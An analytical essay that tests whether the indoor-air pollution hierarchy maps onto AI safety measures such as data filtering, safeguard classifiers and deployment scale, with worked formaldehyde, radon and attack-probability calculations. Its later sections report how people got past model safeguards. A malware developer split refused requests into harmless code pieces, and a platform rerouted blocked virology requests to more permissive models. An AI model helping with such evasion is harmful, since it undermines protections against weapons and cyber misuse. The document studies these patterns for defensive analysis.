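# Source control, filtration and dilution: does the indoor-air hierarchy apply to dangerous AI capabilities?

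## Three ways to clean indoor air and their counterparts in AI

People spend about 90% of their time indoors, according to *Indoor Air Quality*, a public guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency gives three basic strategies for improving indoor air: control the source of the pollution, bring in more outdoor air, or filter the air. It usually prefers source control.

AI developers face a similar problem. A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast amount of text, some of which would help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. The developer can try to keep that text out of training. It can screen what users ask and what the model answers. It can also rely on the scale of the model's use, or limit that scale. A developer with a limited budget has to decide which of these to fund first, and the indoor-air hierarchy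 offers one possible answer.

### The indoor ranking

Source control means removing, sealing or reducing whatever releases a pollutant. EPA's *Improving Indoor Air Quality* gives the examples of sealing or enclosing asbestos and adjusting gas stoves so that they emit less. Ventilation, or dilution, lowers a pollutant's concentration by bringing in outdoor air, for instance through an open window. Filtration, or air cleaning, passes indoor air through a device, such as a table-top air cleaner, that captures some of the pollutants.

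According to EPA, eliminating or reducing individual sources is "usually the most effective way" to improve indoor air, or "in most cases" in the wording of its shorter guide. Source control is preferred to ventilation partly because a steady source keeps emitting while fresh air comes in, and partly because extra outdoor air can raise energy bills. Ventilation also depends on clean outdoor air, and EPA advises care where there is smoke or refuse nearby.

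An air cleaner's performance depends on the share of pollutant it captures and how much air it draws through the filter, so a cleaner with either a poor filter or a weak fan achieves little. Most air cleaners do not remove gases, and a table-top model can be completely ineffective against a strong source nearby. EPA does not recommend air cleaners for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps in from the ground, because they capture only some of its decay products and do not reduce the amount of radon entering the house. The agency's shorter guide says filters "can supplement" the other two strategies.

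According to older guidance for building managers from EPA (2014), source control is generally the most cost-effective approach when someone can identify the particular objects or activities that give off the pollutant (point sources). For a strong source, it may be the only approach that works. The guidance adds a fourth strategy, exposure control, which changes who is near the pollutant and when, and notes that successful efforts often combine several strategies.

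Guidance on indoor air agrees less about what comes after source control. *Evaluating and Managing Indoor Air Quality*, from ASHRAE, the professional society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, also describes eliminating or reducing sources as the primary method for controlling high levels of pollutants. But it counts filtration and other capture techniques as part of that method, and only then turns to dilution with outdoor air. EPA lists ventilation ahead of filters. If the indoor ranking is applied to AI, source control therefore comes firmly first, but the order of filtration and dilution remains unsettled.

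The preference for removing the source is at least as old as the measurement of indoor air. In 1858 the Munich chemist Max Pettenkofer wrote in *Über den Luftwechsel in Wohngebäuden* ("On the Exchange of Air in Dwellings") that a room enclosing a rotting dung heap would remain a disgusting place to live however well it was ventilated. He asked what good it did to bring fresh air into hospital wards and prisons if badly built, stinking commodes fouled it again at once. The building trade still uses the remark as a slogan. *4 Ventilation Quotes That Will Rock Your IAQ World*, a blog post by Energy Vanguard, words it as an order to "remove the pile of manure".

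The slogan leaves out the other half of the German passage, where Pettenkofer reserves ventilation for pollution that removal and careful sealing cannot deal with. He meant pollution from the occupants' lungs and skin, a source that cannot be removed because the dwelling exists for the people in it. His rule was to remove sources that do not belong in the room and to use ventilation for the pollution that comes from its occupants.

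That division also applies to AI. Some text does not belong in a training set, and a developer loses nothing by deleting it. But much of the knowledge that worries safety researchers is dual-use. The microbiology that could help an attacker also helps a hospital laboratory. Such knowledge is more like the occupants' breath than the dung heap, so the rule for dung heaps does not settle what to do with it.

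### How developers train and release a language model

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets these weights. The computer works through a vast collection of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as often the stage that uses the most computation and data. The datasets are often as large as the web, which makes them hard to vet, and researchers have found abusive and illegal content in common ones.

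What a model learns from its training data ends up spread across its weights, so the developer can't remove it afterwards by deleting one part. This makes data filtering appealing, because it removes selected documents or passages before training begins.

Fine-tuning, the next stage, trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests, generally by training on demonstrations or on feedback from people or other AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent progress to techniques applied after the initial training, including refinement for specific tasks and extra computing power while the model composes an answer. If some of a model's abilities arise after pretraining, the pretraining data is not their only source,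 and cleaning it does not address all of them.

A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on its own servers. People use it through an app, or their software sends it requests through a programming interface (API). Because every request and answer passes through those servers, the company can add a safeguard classifier, a separate model or component that judges the text and can block it. The company can also log use, slow down or ban an account, and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

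Open-weight release gives up most of this. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of such models. A company can open a private model later, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Someone who runs the model on a private machine can leave out the classifier, and the developer cannot see what happens there. Serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which, according to the framework, concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for people without that expertise to download.

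The two modes of release overlap. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access and opened the API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a private model through the API, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override safeguards even though the company never releases the weights.

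### The proposed mapping

With these stages in view, the indoor strategies pair up with AI measures as follows.

| Indoor strategy | Household example | Proposed counterpart in AI | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source control | Sealing asbestos | Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Remains in effect unless someone trains the capability back in or supplies the information |
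| Filtration | Table-top air cleaner | Safeguard classifiers on requests and answers | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Ventilation (dilution) | Opening a window | Deployment scale: how many people, copies and requests the model serves | The developer neither sees nor sets it |

Applying the indoor-air hierarchy to AI is an analogy to test against evidence, not an established framework. Product safety has a similar hierarchy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) starts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to handling safety in technical standards. The guide ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because a protection built into a product will probably keep working, whereas a guard can fail or people can defeat it, and users may ignore instructions. The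 paper arranges AI measures in a similar order, from training data to the model, then the monitors and guardrails around it, and finally what developers share with the outside world.

The top of the product-safety order matches the indoor ranking well. Data filtering corresponds to safe design, and classifiers correspond to guards. The order doesn't include dilution, so any support it gives the indoor analogy covers only the first two rows of the table.

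Ziosi and colleagues also doubt how far the first row will hold. They read the evidence as suggesting that developers may be able to produce models that robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering, but not models that lack simpler tendencies such as toxic language. If source control works for some hazards but not others, nobody can rank it first for all of them in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy), treats eliminating a hazard as the first line of defence but accepts that the complexity of frontier AI may sometimes rule it out.

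Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not fit neatly into any row. The knowledge stays in the weights, and fine-tuning makes the model less likely to reveal it. The nearest indoor equivalent is probably sealing asbestos, which EPA classes as source control. But the protection depends on how hard the training is to undo, and anyone can try to undo it in an open-weight model. For that reason, "source control" in AI is best reserved for measures that stop a model from learning a dangerous capability.

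### What "dilution" could mean

The third row is the loosest, because people could apply the word "dilution" to AI in at least three ways.

In AI, dilution could mean that the developer leaves harmful documents in the training set and adds much more harmless text, so that the harmful documents make up a smaller fraction of what the model learns from.

Dilution could describe use, which is the reading in the table. As the number of ordinary requests grows into the millions, misuse becomes a smaller share of everything the model does. However, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less misuse. Ten harmful requests are 1% of a thousand requests and 0.001% of a million, but there are still ten of them. Ventilation reduces the amount of pollutant a person inhales with each breath, whereas harmless conversations elsewhere do nothing for the victim of a successful misuse. New users may also bring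 new misuse, much as an open window lets in smoke when there is a fire outside.

Dilution could also describe limits on how much any one user can do. For privately served models, Tse and colleagues mention capping the rate of requests and revoking accounts after misuse. These controls may well be useful, but they are closer to turning down a burner than to opening a window, and calling them dilution hides that they act on the person making the requests.

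Evidence for one of these readings has little bearing on the others. An experiment that mixes harmless text into a training set cannot show whether a growing user base makes a model safer, and a company's usage records cannot show what effect a cleaner or more dilute dataset would have had.

### What a successful transfer would require

The indoor ranking applies to AI only if the same order of preference holds there for the same reasons. If the two rankings agree only by coincidence, the indoor one gives no guidance in a new case.

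Tse and colleagues argue that when a developer releases a model's weights, the burden of reducing risk moves upstream to pretraining, and that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. The second point fits the indoor reasoning well, since the source is no longer there. In the first, data filtering comes out on top because release has removed the alternatives, just as removing the dung heap is the best plan for a room without windows. It does not follow that data filtering beats classifiers for a company that serves its own model and can use both. Tse and colleagues also recommend defence in depth, which combines filtered data with other safeguards so that one can stop what another misses.

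Removing a source of indoor pollution is often cheaper than heating or cooling extra outdoor air year after year, but in AI, source control may cost more than the alternatives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that experiments on pretraining data are expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback. Developers can add or change external monitors and guardrails without retraining the underlying model. A developer that discovers a gap in its data filter after pretraining must accept the gap, patch the model by other means, or pay to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

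## Why ventilation alone is not enough: calculations and measurements in buildings

The case for the indoor ranking starts with a calculation of how much pollutant enters and leaves a room's air. Suppose a source releases E micrograms (µg) of a pollutant an hour. Ventilation replaces Q cubic metres of indoor air an hour with clean outdoor air. An air cleaner draws in F cubic metres an hour and captures a fraction η (eta) of the pollutant in that air. If the room is well mixed, the concentration C is the same everywhere, so ventilation removes QC micrograms an hour and the air cleaner removes ηFC.

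The concentration rises until the room loses as much pollutant as it gains. At that point E = QC + ηFC, which rearranges to

C = E/(Q + ηF).

Suppose, for example, that a 250 m³ home has no air cleaner and a source that emits 5,000 µg/h. The home's air exchange rate is the volume of outdoor air that enters each hour divided by the home's volume.

| Outdoor airflow (m³/h) | Air exchange rate (per hour) | Concentration (µg/m³) | Fall from the row above (µg/m³) |
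|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 200 | – |
| 50 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 25 | 25 |

Each doubling of the airflow halves the concentration, but it takes twice as much extra air as the previous doubling and lowers the concentration by half as much.

Halving the source to 2,500 µg/h while keeping the airflow at 50 m³/h lowers the concentration from 100 to 50 µg/m³, the same drop as from doubling the airflow. The arithmetic alone is therefore no reason to rank source control above ventilation.

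The air cleaner's term, ηF, has the same units as the outdoor airflow. EPA's *Residential Air Cleaners* (2018) calls this product the clean air delivery rate and describes it as the most helpful guide to a portable cleaner's performance. A cleaner that captures half the particles from 200 m³/h of air delivers the equivalent of 100 m³/h of clean air. One that captures 99% but moves only 50 m³/h delivers about 50 m³/h, half as much despite its better filter.

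Adding the 100 m³/h cleaner to the home with 50 m³/h of outdoor air lowers the concentration from 100 to 33 µg/m³. Halving the source then lowers it to 17 µg/m³, while doubling the outdoor air instead lowers it only to 25 µg/m³. Halving the source halves the concentration regardless of how the pollutant is removed. Doubling the outdoor air leaves the airflow through the filter unchanged, so it halves the concentration only when ventilation is the sole means of removal.

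### Costs and conditions that break the tie

The most obvious drawback of ventilation is the energy needed to heat the incoming air. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree Celsius takes about a third of a watt-hour. If it is 20 degrees colder outside than in, heating an extra 100 m³/h takes about 670 watts, or 16 kilowatt-hours a day. In the table, that extra airflow lowers the concentration from 50 to 25 µg/m³. The first doubling of ventilation, which lowers the concentration from 200 to 100 µg/m³, takes only about 4 kilowatt-hours a day. Halving the concentration therefore takes little energy when a home has very little ventilation, and each further halving takes more. A heat recovery ventilator, which uses the outgoing air to warm the incoming air, reduces the energy needed.

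The calculation also assumed clean outdoor air. Suppose instead that wildfire smoke outside measures 40 µg/m³, there is no source indoors, and the air cleaner delivers 100 m³/h. The indoor level settles at about 13 µg/m³ with 50 m³/h of outdoor air and at about 27 µg/m³ with 200 m³/h. Opening the windows therefore doubles the smoke that occupants breathe, whereas removing an indoor source never increases their exposure.

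The air in real rooms is not perfectly mixed either. Someone stripping paint or leaning over a frying pan breathes the fumes before they have spread through the room, so lowering the average concentration may help that person very little. For painting, welding and similar jobs, EPA suggests as much ventilation as possible or working outdoors. It also recommends kitchen and bathroom fans that blow directly outside. These fans remove the pollutant before most of it reaches the rest of the home, so they fall between ventilation and source control.

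For the gases that most air cleaners miss, η is zero, so a stronger fan makes no difference. EPA reviewed the research up to early 2018 and found that most studies of high-efficiency portable cleaners reported reductions in particle exposure of roughly 50% or more. The very few studies of gases in homes did not show consistent reductions. Activated carbon and similar materials capture some gases, but they fill up and need regular replacement. Several other gas-cleaning technologies can produce harmful by-products.

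An air cleaner also works only while it is on, and according to EPA, air cleaners typically run for less than a quarter of the hours in a year. Some studies found that people used portable models enthusiastically at first, then turned them off or put them in storage, often because of the noise. The delivery rate on the packaging usually applies to the highest and loudest setting. If the cleaner in the example ran for a quarter of the time, in long stretches, the average concentration would be about 83 µg/m³ instead of 33, a reduction of 17% instead of 67%.

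These are good reasons to prefer source control, but they depend on the climate, the neighbourhood and the people in the building. In a mild place with clean outdoor air, ventilation could easily be the cheaper choice. The ranking is a rule of thumb for typical buildings, and we need measurements in real homes to see how large the difference is.

### Formaldehyde: a source that responds to ventilation

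*Formaldehyde and acetaldehyde exposure mitigation in US residences* (Hult, Willem and colleagues, 2014) measured the effects of ventilation and source control. Formaldehyde is a gas that causes cancer in humans. In homes, it comes mainly from building materials such as composite wood, coatings and insulation.

The ventilation experiment took place in nine residences: seven houses and two single-room guest units. The researchers aimed for 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 air changes per hour in each. They kept the temperature near 22°C, held each setting for at least two days and sampled the air on the last afternoon. Earlier studies had compared different homes and disagreed about whether ventilation affected formaldehyde levels. Differences in temperature, humidity and building materials between homes can hide the effect, and changing the ventilation within one home avoids most of that problem.

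More ventilation lowered formaldehyde concentrations in all nine residences, but generally by less than C = E/Q predicts for a constant E, because E rose as ventilation increased. Formaldehyde passes from a board into a thin layer of air at its surface, and from there into the room. When ventilation lowers the concentration in the room, the difference between the surface and the room grows, and the gas leaves the board faster.

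The researchers described this with the formula

C = Ceq·kL/(A + kL).

A is the air exchange rate, and Ceq is the concentration the room would reach with no ventilation. The transport coefficient k describes how fast the gas moves from the surface into the room air, and L is the area of emitting material per cubic metre of air. Each cubic metre of air gains kL(Ceq − C) an hour from the materials and loses A × C to ventilation. Setting the two equal and solving for C gives the formula.

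Suppose Ceq is 100 µg/m³ and kL is 0.3 per hour, both within the range that Hult and colleagues estimated for their homes. At air exchange rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 per hour, the concentration is 60, 43 and 27 µg/m³. If the source emitted at a constant rate, the concentration would fall from 60 to 30 and then 15 µg/m³. Instead, emission from the materials nearly doubles as ventilation increases, from 12 to 22 µg per hour per cubic metre of air.

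To estimate how much of ventilation's benefit this takes away, the researchers compared the slopes of the two curves at 0.35 air changes an hour, a common benchmark. Across the homes, extra ventilation was 40 to 100% as effective as constant emission would predict, and their summary for practitioners puts the loss at 20 to 60%. The formula gives a similar result. If the two curves pass through the same point, the ratio of their slopes is A/(A + kL), so the estimated kL values of 0.10 to 0.46 per hour give a loss of 22 to 57%.

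The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the study covered only nine residences, the measured air exchange rates could be off by about 18%, and three houses never reached the full range of target rates. The effect also does not apply to every pollutant. Emissions of acetaldehyde, a related gas, depended much less on the ventilation rate, probably because more of it came from occasional events such as cooking.

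Where the effect does occur, it can favour source control. Replacing the materials with ones that have half the Ceq halves the concentration at any ventilation rate. In the example above, halving it through ventilation would mean going from 0.2 to 0.7 air changes an hour, three and a half times as much air. Removing half of the original material helps less, because it halves L but leaves Ceq unchanged. The concentration then falls from 60 to 43 µg/m³, the same as if ventilation were doubled.

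Faster emission also has a long-term benefit because it uses up the source sooner. Suppose the materials in a home of volume V hold M micrograms of formaldehyde, all of which eventually leaves with the outgoing air. Ventilation removes AVC micrograms an hour, where A is the air exchange rate and C is the concentration, and these losses total M over the life of the source. Total exposure, measured as concentration added up over time, is therefore M/(AV). Doubling the air exchange rate halves it, whether or not the emission rate is constant.

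Hult and colleagues take this result from earlier modelling by Max Sherman and Erin Hult. It applies to people who live with the material from installation until it is depleted. The authors also caution that long-term health effects may depend on the pattern of exposure as well as the total amount. With those qualifications, ventilation's shortfall is mainly a short-term problem.

### What low-emission materials achieved

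To study source control, the same team visited 13 homes in New Mexico whose builders had used certified low-emission materials. It combined the 11 that had ventilation measurements with four low-emission homes from the ventilation experiment, and compared these 15 homes with 59 conventional ones, most of them from an earlier survey in California.

At 0.35 air changes an hour, the fitted curves gave 34 µg/m³ of formaldehyde for the low-emission homes and 46 for the conventional ones, a difference of 27%. After adjustment for temperature, humidity and the age of the home, the difference was 42%, plus or minus 10 percentage points. Age matters because new materials emit the most, and the New Mexico homes had a median age of less than a year, while the Californian ones were typically more than three years old. The difference was larger in poorly ventilated homes, reaching 60% after adjustment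 at 0.1 air changes an hour.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the ventilation experiment. The two groups of homes were in different places, and the researchers sampled the air for 40 minutes in one group and 24 hours in the other. The adjustments use correction factors from other studies. Hult and colleagues also cite a Finnish study of 14 new homes with low-emission materials, where levels of volatile organic compounds (the class of chemicals that includes formaldehyde) were comparable to those in conventional Californian homes. Low-emission materials also did not reduce acetaldehyde.

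Even if the 42% is taken at face value, source control through the change in materials is only about as effective as a feasible increase in ventilation. With the estimated values of kL, doubling the air exchange rate from 0.35 to 0.7 an hour would lower formaldehyde by 30 to 44%.

Neither method alone brought formaldehyde down to 9 µg/m³, California's reference level for long-term exposure, so Hult and colleagues recommend combining them. Even a low-emission home might need much more ventilation than the homes in the experiment had. If kL is 0.3 per hour, the formula gives about two air changes an hour to reach the reference level, compared with about three for a typical conventional home.

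The authors still prefer source control, "for robustness". Low-emission boards work regardless of how the ventilation is set. Every New Mexico home they visited had a heat recovery ventilator, yet the average air exchange rate was only 0.26 an hour, and just one home had its system set to bring in outdoor air continuously at the minimum rate. The authors do consider more ventilation a suitable response in a home that already has too much formaldehyde, and they suggest it for new conventional homes during the first year or two.

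### Tobacco smoke and radon

Formaldehyde has a reference level that a building can at least aim for, but tobacco smoke has none. ASHRAE's policy brief *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* (updated June 2026) states that no competent authority has identified an acceptable level of exposure for non-smokers or expects to find one. Other strategies can reduce exposure, but health authorities recognise only indoor smoking bans as effective control.

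In the room balance, more airflow lowers the concentration, but only removing the source brings it to zero. If every exposure carries some risk, then only removing the source eliminates the risk. This supports a complete ban much more than a partial one, because halving the number of cigarettes would leave the same kind of residual risk as doubling the ventilation.

A ban is also practical, since a building can function without smoking. ASHRAE extends its advice to e-cigarettes and argues for banning involuntary exposure as a precaution, although there is less evidence on second-hand exposure to them. If an owner still allows smoking or vaping, ASHRAE asks designers to explain the limits of engineering controls to the client.

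ASHRAE's formal position on tobacco smoke was due to expire on 28 June 2026. The society's *Minutes Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) record a February vote to begin revising it, and it is unclear whether the society has since adopted a new version. The reasons given in ASHRAE's *Technology Council Winter Conference Las Vegas* (2026) concern new knowledge about e-cigarettes, legal cannabis and ceremonial smoke, not doubts about smoking bans.

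Radon has no known safe level either, according to EPA's *Radon Publications, Webinars, and Videos*, but it cannot be banned because it forms from uranium in soil and rock. Air pressure inside a house is usually lower than in the ground around the foundation, so the house draws radon in through cracks. EPA's *Consumer's Guide to Radon Reduction* (2016) recommends repairs at 4 picocuries per litre, a measure of radioactivity in air, and suggests considering them between 2 and 4. Outdoor air contains about 0.4, and current methods can bring most homes down to 2 or below. The action level is therefore a practical compromise, and some risk remains below it.

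EPA generally recommends methods that stop radon from entering over methods that reduce it afterwards. The most common, and usually the most reliable, is active subslab suction. A contractor inserts one or more pipes through the floor slab into the soil or crushed rock below, and a fan draws the radon up and releases it outdoors, where it quickly disperses. Some systems reduce radon by up to 99%. Achieving a 99% reduction by dilution alone would take a hundred times the original airflow, assuming radon entered at a constant rate and the outdoor air contained none.

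Ventilation still has a supporting role. Camp Lejeune's *Radon Mitigation and Action Level*, guidance from a US Marine Corps base, describes natural ventilation as a short-term option that gives variable results and loses a significant amount of heated or cooled air. CDC's *Reducing Radon Levels in Your Home*, from the US public health agency, advises people to consider increasing ventilation and sealing cracks even when their radon level is below 4 pCi/L.

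Radon also shows that acting near the source is not always reliable. EPA does not recommend sealing cracks alone, because that has not lowered radon significantly or consistently. The entry points are hard to find, and as the house settles, old cracks reopen and new ones form. Soil suction does work, but it depends on a fan, which needs electricity and maintenance just as an air cleaner does. EPA's checklist for homeowners includes a device that warns them when the system fails. Soil suction still deserves its place in the hierarchy because it intercepts radon before the occupants can breathe it, even though it leaves the uranium in the ground and dilutes the gas outdoors.

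### When the occupants are the source

A person with a respiratory infection breathes out particles that carry the virus, sometimes before anyone knows they are ill. Keeping sick people at home and wearing masks reduce this source. But the managers of a school or office cannot reduce E to zero, so this is the kind of pollution for which Pettenkofer reserved ventilation.

The managers have little control over E, so they can only raise Q + ηF. Filtration is a good option here because filters can capture the particles that carry the virus. A cleaner that delivers 100 m³/h of particle-free air lowers the average concentration as much as 100 m³/h of outdoor air does, without the heating cost or the risk of bringing in smoke. In cold weather or during a wildfire, filtration may well be the better choice, although EPA usually puts ventilation before filters.

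There is reasonable evidence that filters lower exposure. EPA includes viruses among the particles in indoor air, and the reductions of about 50% in its review came from portable cleaners in homes. In a central heating or cooling system, a filter rated MERV 13 on the standard US scale must capture at least half of the particles between 0.3 and 1 micrometre across, while a MERV 11 filter has to capture only a fifth. The evidence on health is more limited. The review lists mostly modest improvements in allergy, asthma and signs of cardiovascular disease, which do not establish how many infections an air cleaner prevents.

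The pandemic also changed professional priorities. In February 2026, ASHRAE's technology council proposed revising the society's general position on indoor air, partly because Covid-19 had made airborne disease more prominent, according to its minutes. ASHRAE's *Position Documents* lists a separate position on infectious aerosols, last revised in October 2022.

The value of extra clean air depends on how dose relates to infection. Suppose each inhaled particle has a small, independent chance of causing an infection, and let D be the average number of inhaled particles that would cause one. The probability of infection is then 1 − e^(−D). Doubling the clean air halves D. If D was 0.1, the probability falls by almost half, from 9.5% to 4.9%. If D was 3, it falls only from 95% to 78%. A modest improvement in ventilation therefore reduces risk by a much smaller proportion for people who are heavily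 exposed, such as someone talking face to face with the infected person.

### Individual exposure and total exposure

So far, the number of people in the room has stayed the same. If dilution also exposes more people to the pollutant, that matters a great deal.

Suppose that a year's exposure to a pollutant at 100 µg/m³ gives each person a 1% chance of disease, and that risk is proportional to dose. Among 1,000 people, the expected number of cases is ten. If the same pollutant is spread over 2,000 people at 50 µg/m³, each person's risk is 0.5%, and the expected number of cases is still ten. The original 1,000 people are safer only because another 1,000 now share the risk. A ventilation system that moves smoke from one flat into the flat next door has this effect.

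By contrast, if opening a window halves the concentration for the original 1,000 people, the expected number of cases among them falls to five. Ventilation lowers total harm because it moves the pollutant outdoors, where it usually disperses so widely that people inhale very little of it. A lower concentration does not reduce total harm if the number of people exposed rises in proportion.

The result also depends on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. If the pollutant were harmless below 60 µg/m³, diluting it to 50 µg/m³ and spreading it over 2,000 people would prevent every case.

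When doses are high, spreading infectious particles over more people can instead increase the number of infections. By the formula above, ten people with D = 2 each have an 86% chance of infection, so we would expect about 8.6 infections. If the same particles are spread over 20 people with D = 1, each person's chance drops to 63%, but the expected number of infections rises to 12.6.

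## Why a model's outputs are not a fixed emission

In the room balance, C = E/(Q + ηF), the source is a single number, E. A chipboard shelf gives off E micrograms an hour, and nobody in the room is trying to make it give off more. The assumptions behind the balance and the exposure calculations based on it suit gases and particles fairly well, but they suit a language model much less well when someone is trying to misuse it.

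| Assumption | In a room | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The source is steady | A material emits at a fairly predictable rate | The output depends on what the user asks and supplies |
| The pollutant does not adapt | Gases and particles do not look for gaps in the defences | People who meet a refusal change the request, the account or the model |
| Harm grows with concentration | A lower concentration means a smaller dose | One useful answer may be enough, and anyone can copy it |
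| The stock runs out | The formaldehyde in a board eventually escapes | Answering does not use up what the model knows |

### Outputs depend on the request

Assuming a steady source is a simplification even for indoor air. But Hult and colleagues point out that bursts of acetaldehyde from cooking can look the same as constant emission in daily measurements. An average rate is therefore enough, as long as adjusting the ventilation doesn't change it.

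A language model produces nothing until it receives a request. It then builds the answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. Depending on the request, the same weights can produce a bread recipe or advice on breaking into a network. The model can also refuse a request one time and answer it the next. Users can add information to the model's context, such as a pasted manual or web search results, so an answer may contain facts that the model never learned in training.

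It is also hard to say which outputs count as the pollutant. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer instead asked for building blocks of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. In OpenAI's view, these pieces were not malicious in themselves, so a count of plainly harmful answers would have missed them.

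Risk models for AI misuse therefore replace E with several quantities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from cyberattacks from four factors. In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts a year, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success does $100,000 of damage, the expected damage is $1 million a year. Halving any factor halves the damage only if the others stay the same.

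Murray and colleagues built nine such scenarios. In seven, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage, and all four factors contributed to the increase. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one scenario. They disagreed much less about the chance of success than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which are the factors that depend most on people's choices.

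*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar product, with an extra factor for the exposure each form of release creates, and sums the results across routes to harm. Deployment scale therefore multiplies the calculated harm, whereas extra airflow divides the pollutant concentration in a room.

### Many attempts with a small chance of success

Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer has a probability p of succeeding. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. So

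P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5% after 10,000 attempts and over 99.99% after 1,000,000. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 10. A test with a few thousand requests could easily find no failures in a model that will fail repeatedly once millions of people use it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the formula in which every request has its own p. It found that many requests that are usually refused still have a small chance of getting a useful answer, and that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest p. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that when unchanged requests were repeated, the success rate was 100%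 if any answer without a refusal phrase counted, but 50% if another model judged the answers.

The formula can overestimate the effect of repetition if some tasks are much harder than others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite tests of prompt injection, which uses inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p would be about 6.7%, and attackers with a hundred attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. But the tests would give the same result if attackers always succeeded within ten attempts on half the tasks and never succeeded on the rest. The success rate would then stay at 50% however many more attempts they made.

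*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern. As a model makes more independent attempts at a single problem, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially. The average of that chance across many problems can shrink much more slowly if some of the problems are very hard.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from failure. Suppose p starts at 1 in 100,000 and doubles after every 10,000 attempts as the attacker finds better wording. After 40,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 78%, compared with 33% if p had stayed the same.

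A safeguard that halves p does not reduce the expected number of successes if the number of attempts doubles. With p at 1 in 200,000 and 2,000,000 attempts, the expected number is still ten. Some of the increase in attempts results from the safeguard itself, because a person who keeps trying until something works needs 1/p attempts on average. Halving p doubles that average, but the person still succeeds.

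The safeguard helps only if people give up. For someone who stops after 100 attempts, halving p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, from 10% to 5% lowers the overall chance of success only from 99.997% to 99.4%. Halving p from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the overall chance from 9.5% to 4.9%. A safeguard therefore has to be quite strong before further improvements greatly reduce a patient attacker's chance of success.

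Formaldehyde shows a milder form of the same effect. In the earlier example, quadrupling the ventilation raised emission by a factor of about 1.8, so the concentration fell by 55% instead of 75%. Similarly, if a safeguard cut p by 75% but attempts rose by a factor of 1.8, expected successes would fall by 55%.

However, increased formaldehyde emission can never cancel the benefit of ventilation, because a board releases the gas at a limited rate even in perfectly clean air. The number of attempts has no such limit, especially when software sends the requests. If attempts rose fivefold while p fell to a quarter of its value, expected successes would increase by 25%. The extra emission also uses up the formaldehyde sooner, whereas the attacker may learn from extra attempts.

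### What people do when a safeguard blocks them

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an operator who adapted to the company's safeguards. The operator ran a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request connected with research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and the company banned the accounts involved. The operator was back within days. The platform already used a competitor's model as a fallback for requests Claude would refuse, and its developer later changed it to route biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, but someone who did could use the same methods.

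How much a block achieves then depends on the user's next best option. In another of Anthropic's cases, classifiers on the stronger models limited a bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models for several weeks. Anthropic judged that those models gave limited, mostly clerical help. If an equally capable and more permissive model had been available, the same classifiers might have achieved very little. Switching is common enough that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people may use different models at different stages of an operation.

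Risk analysts have already met this problem with bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed that risk with event trees, which break a possible disaster into steps and give each step a probability. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* objected that this method suits storms and equipment failures, whereas terrorists observe defences and choose their attacks accordingly. It recommended also exploring models in which the attacker picks the most damaging option still available.

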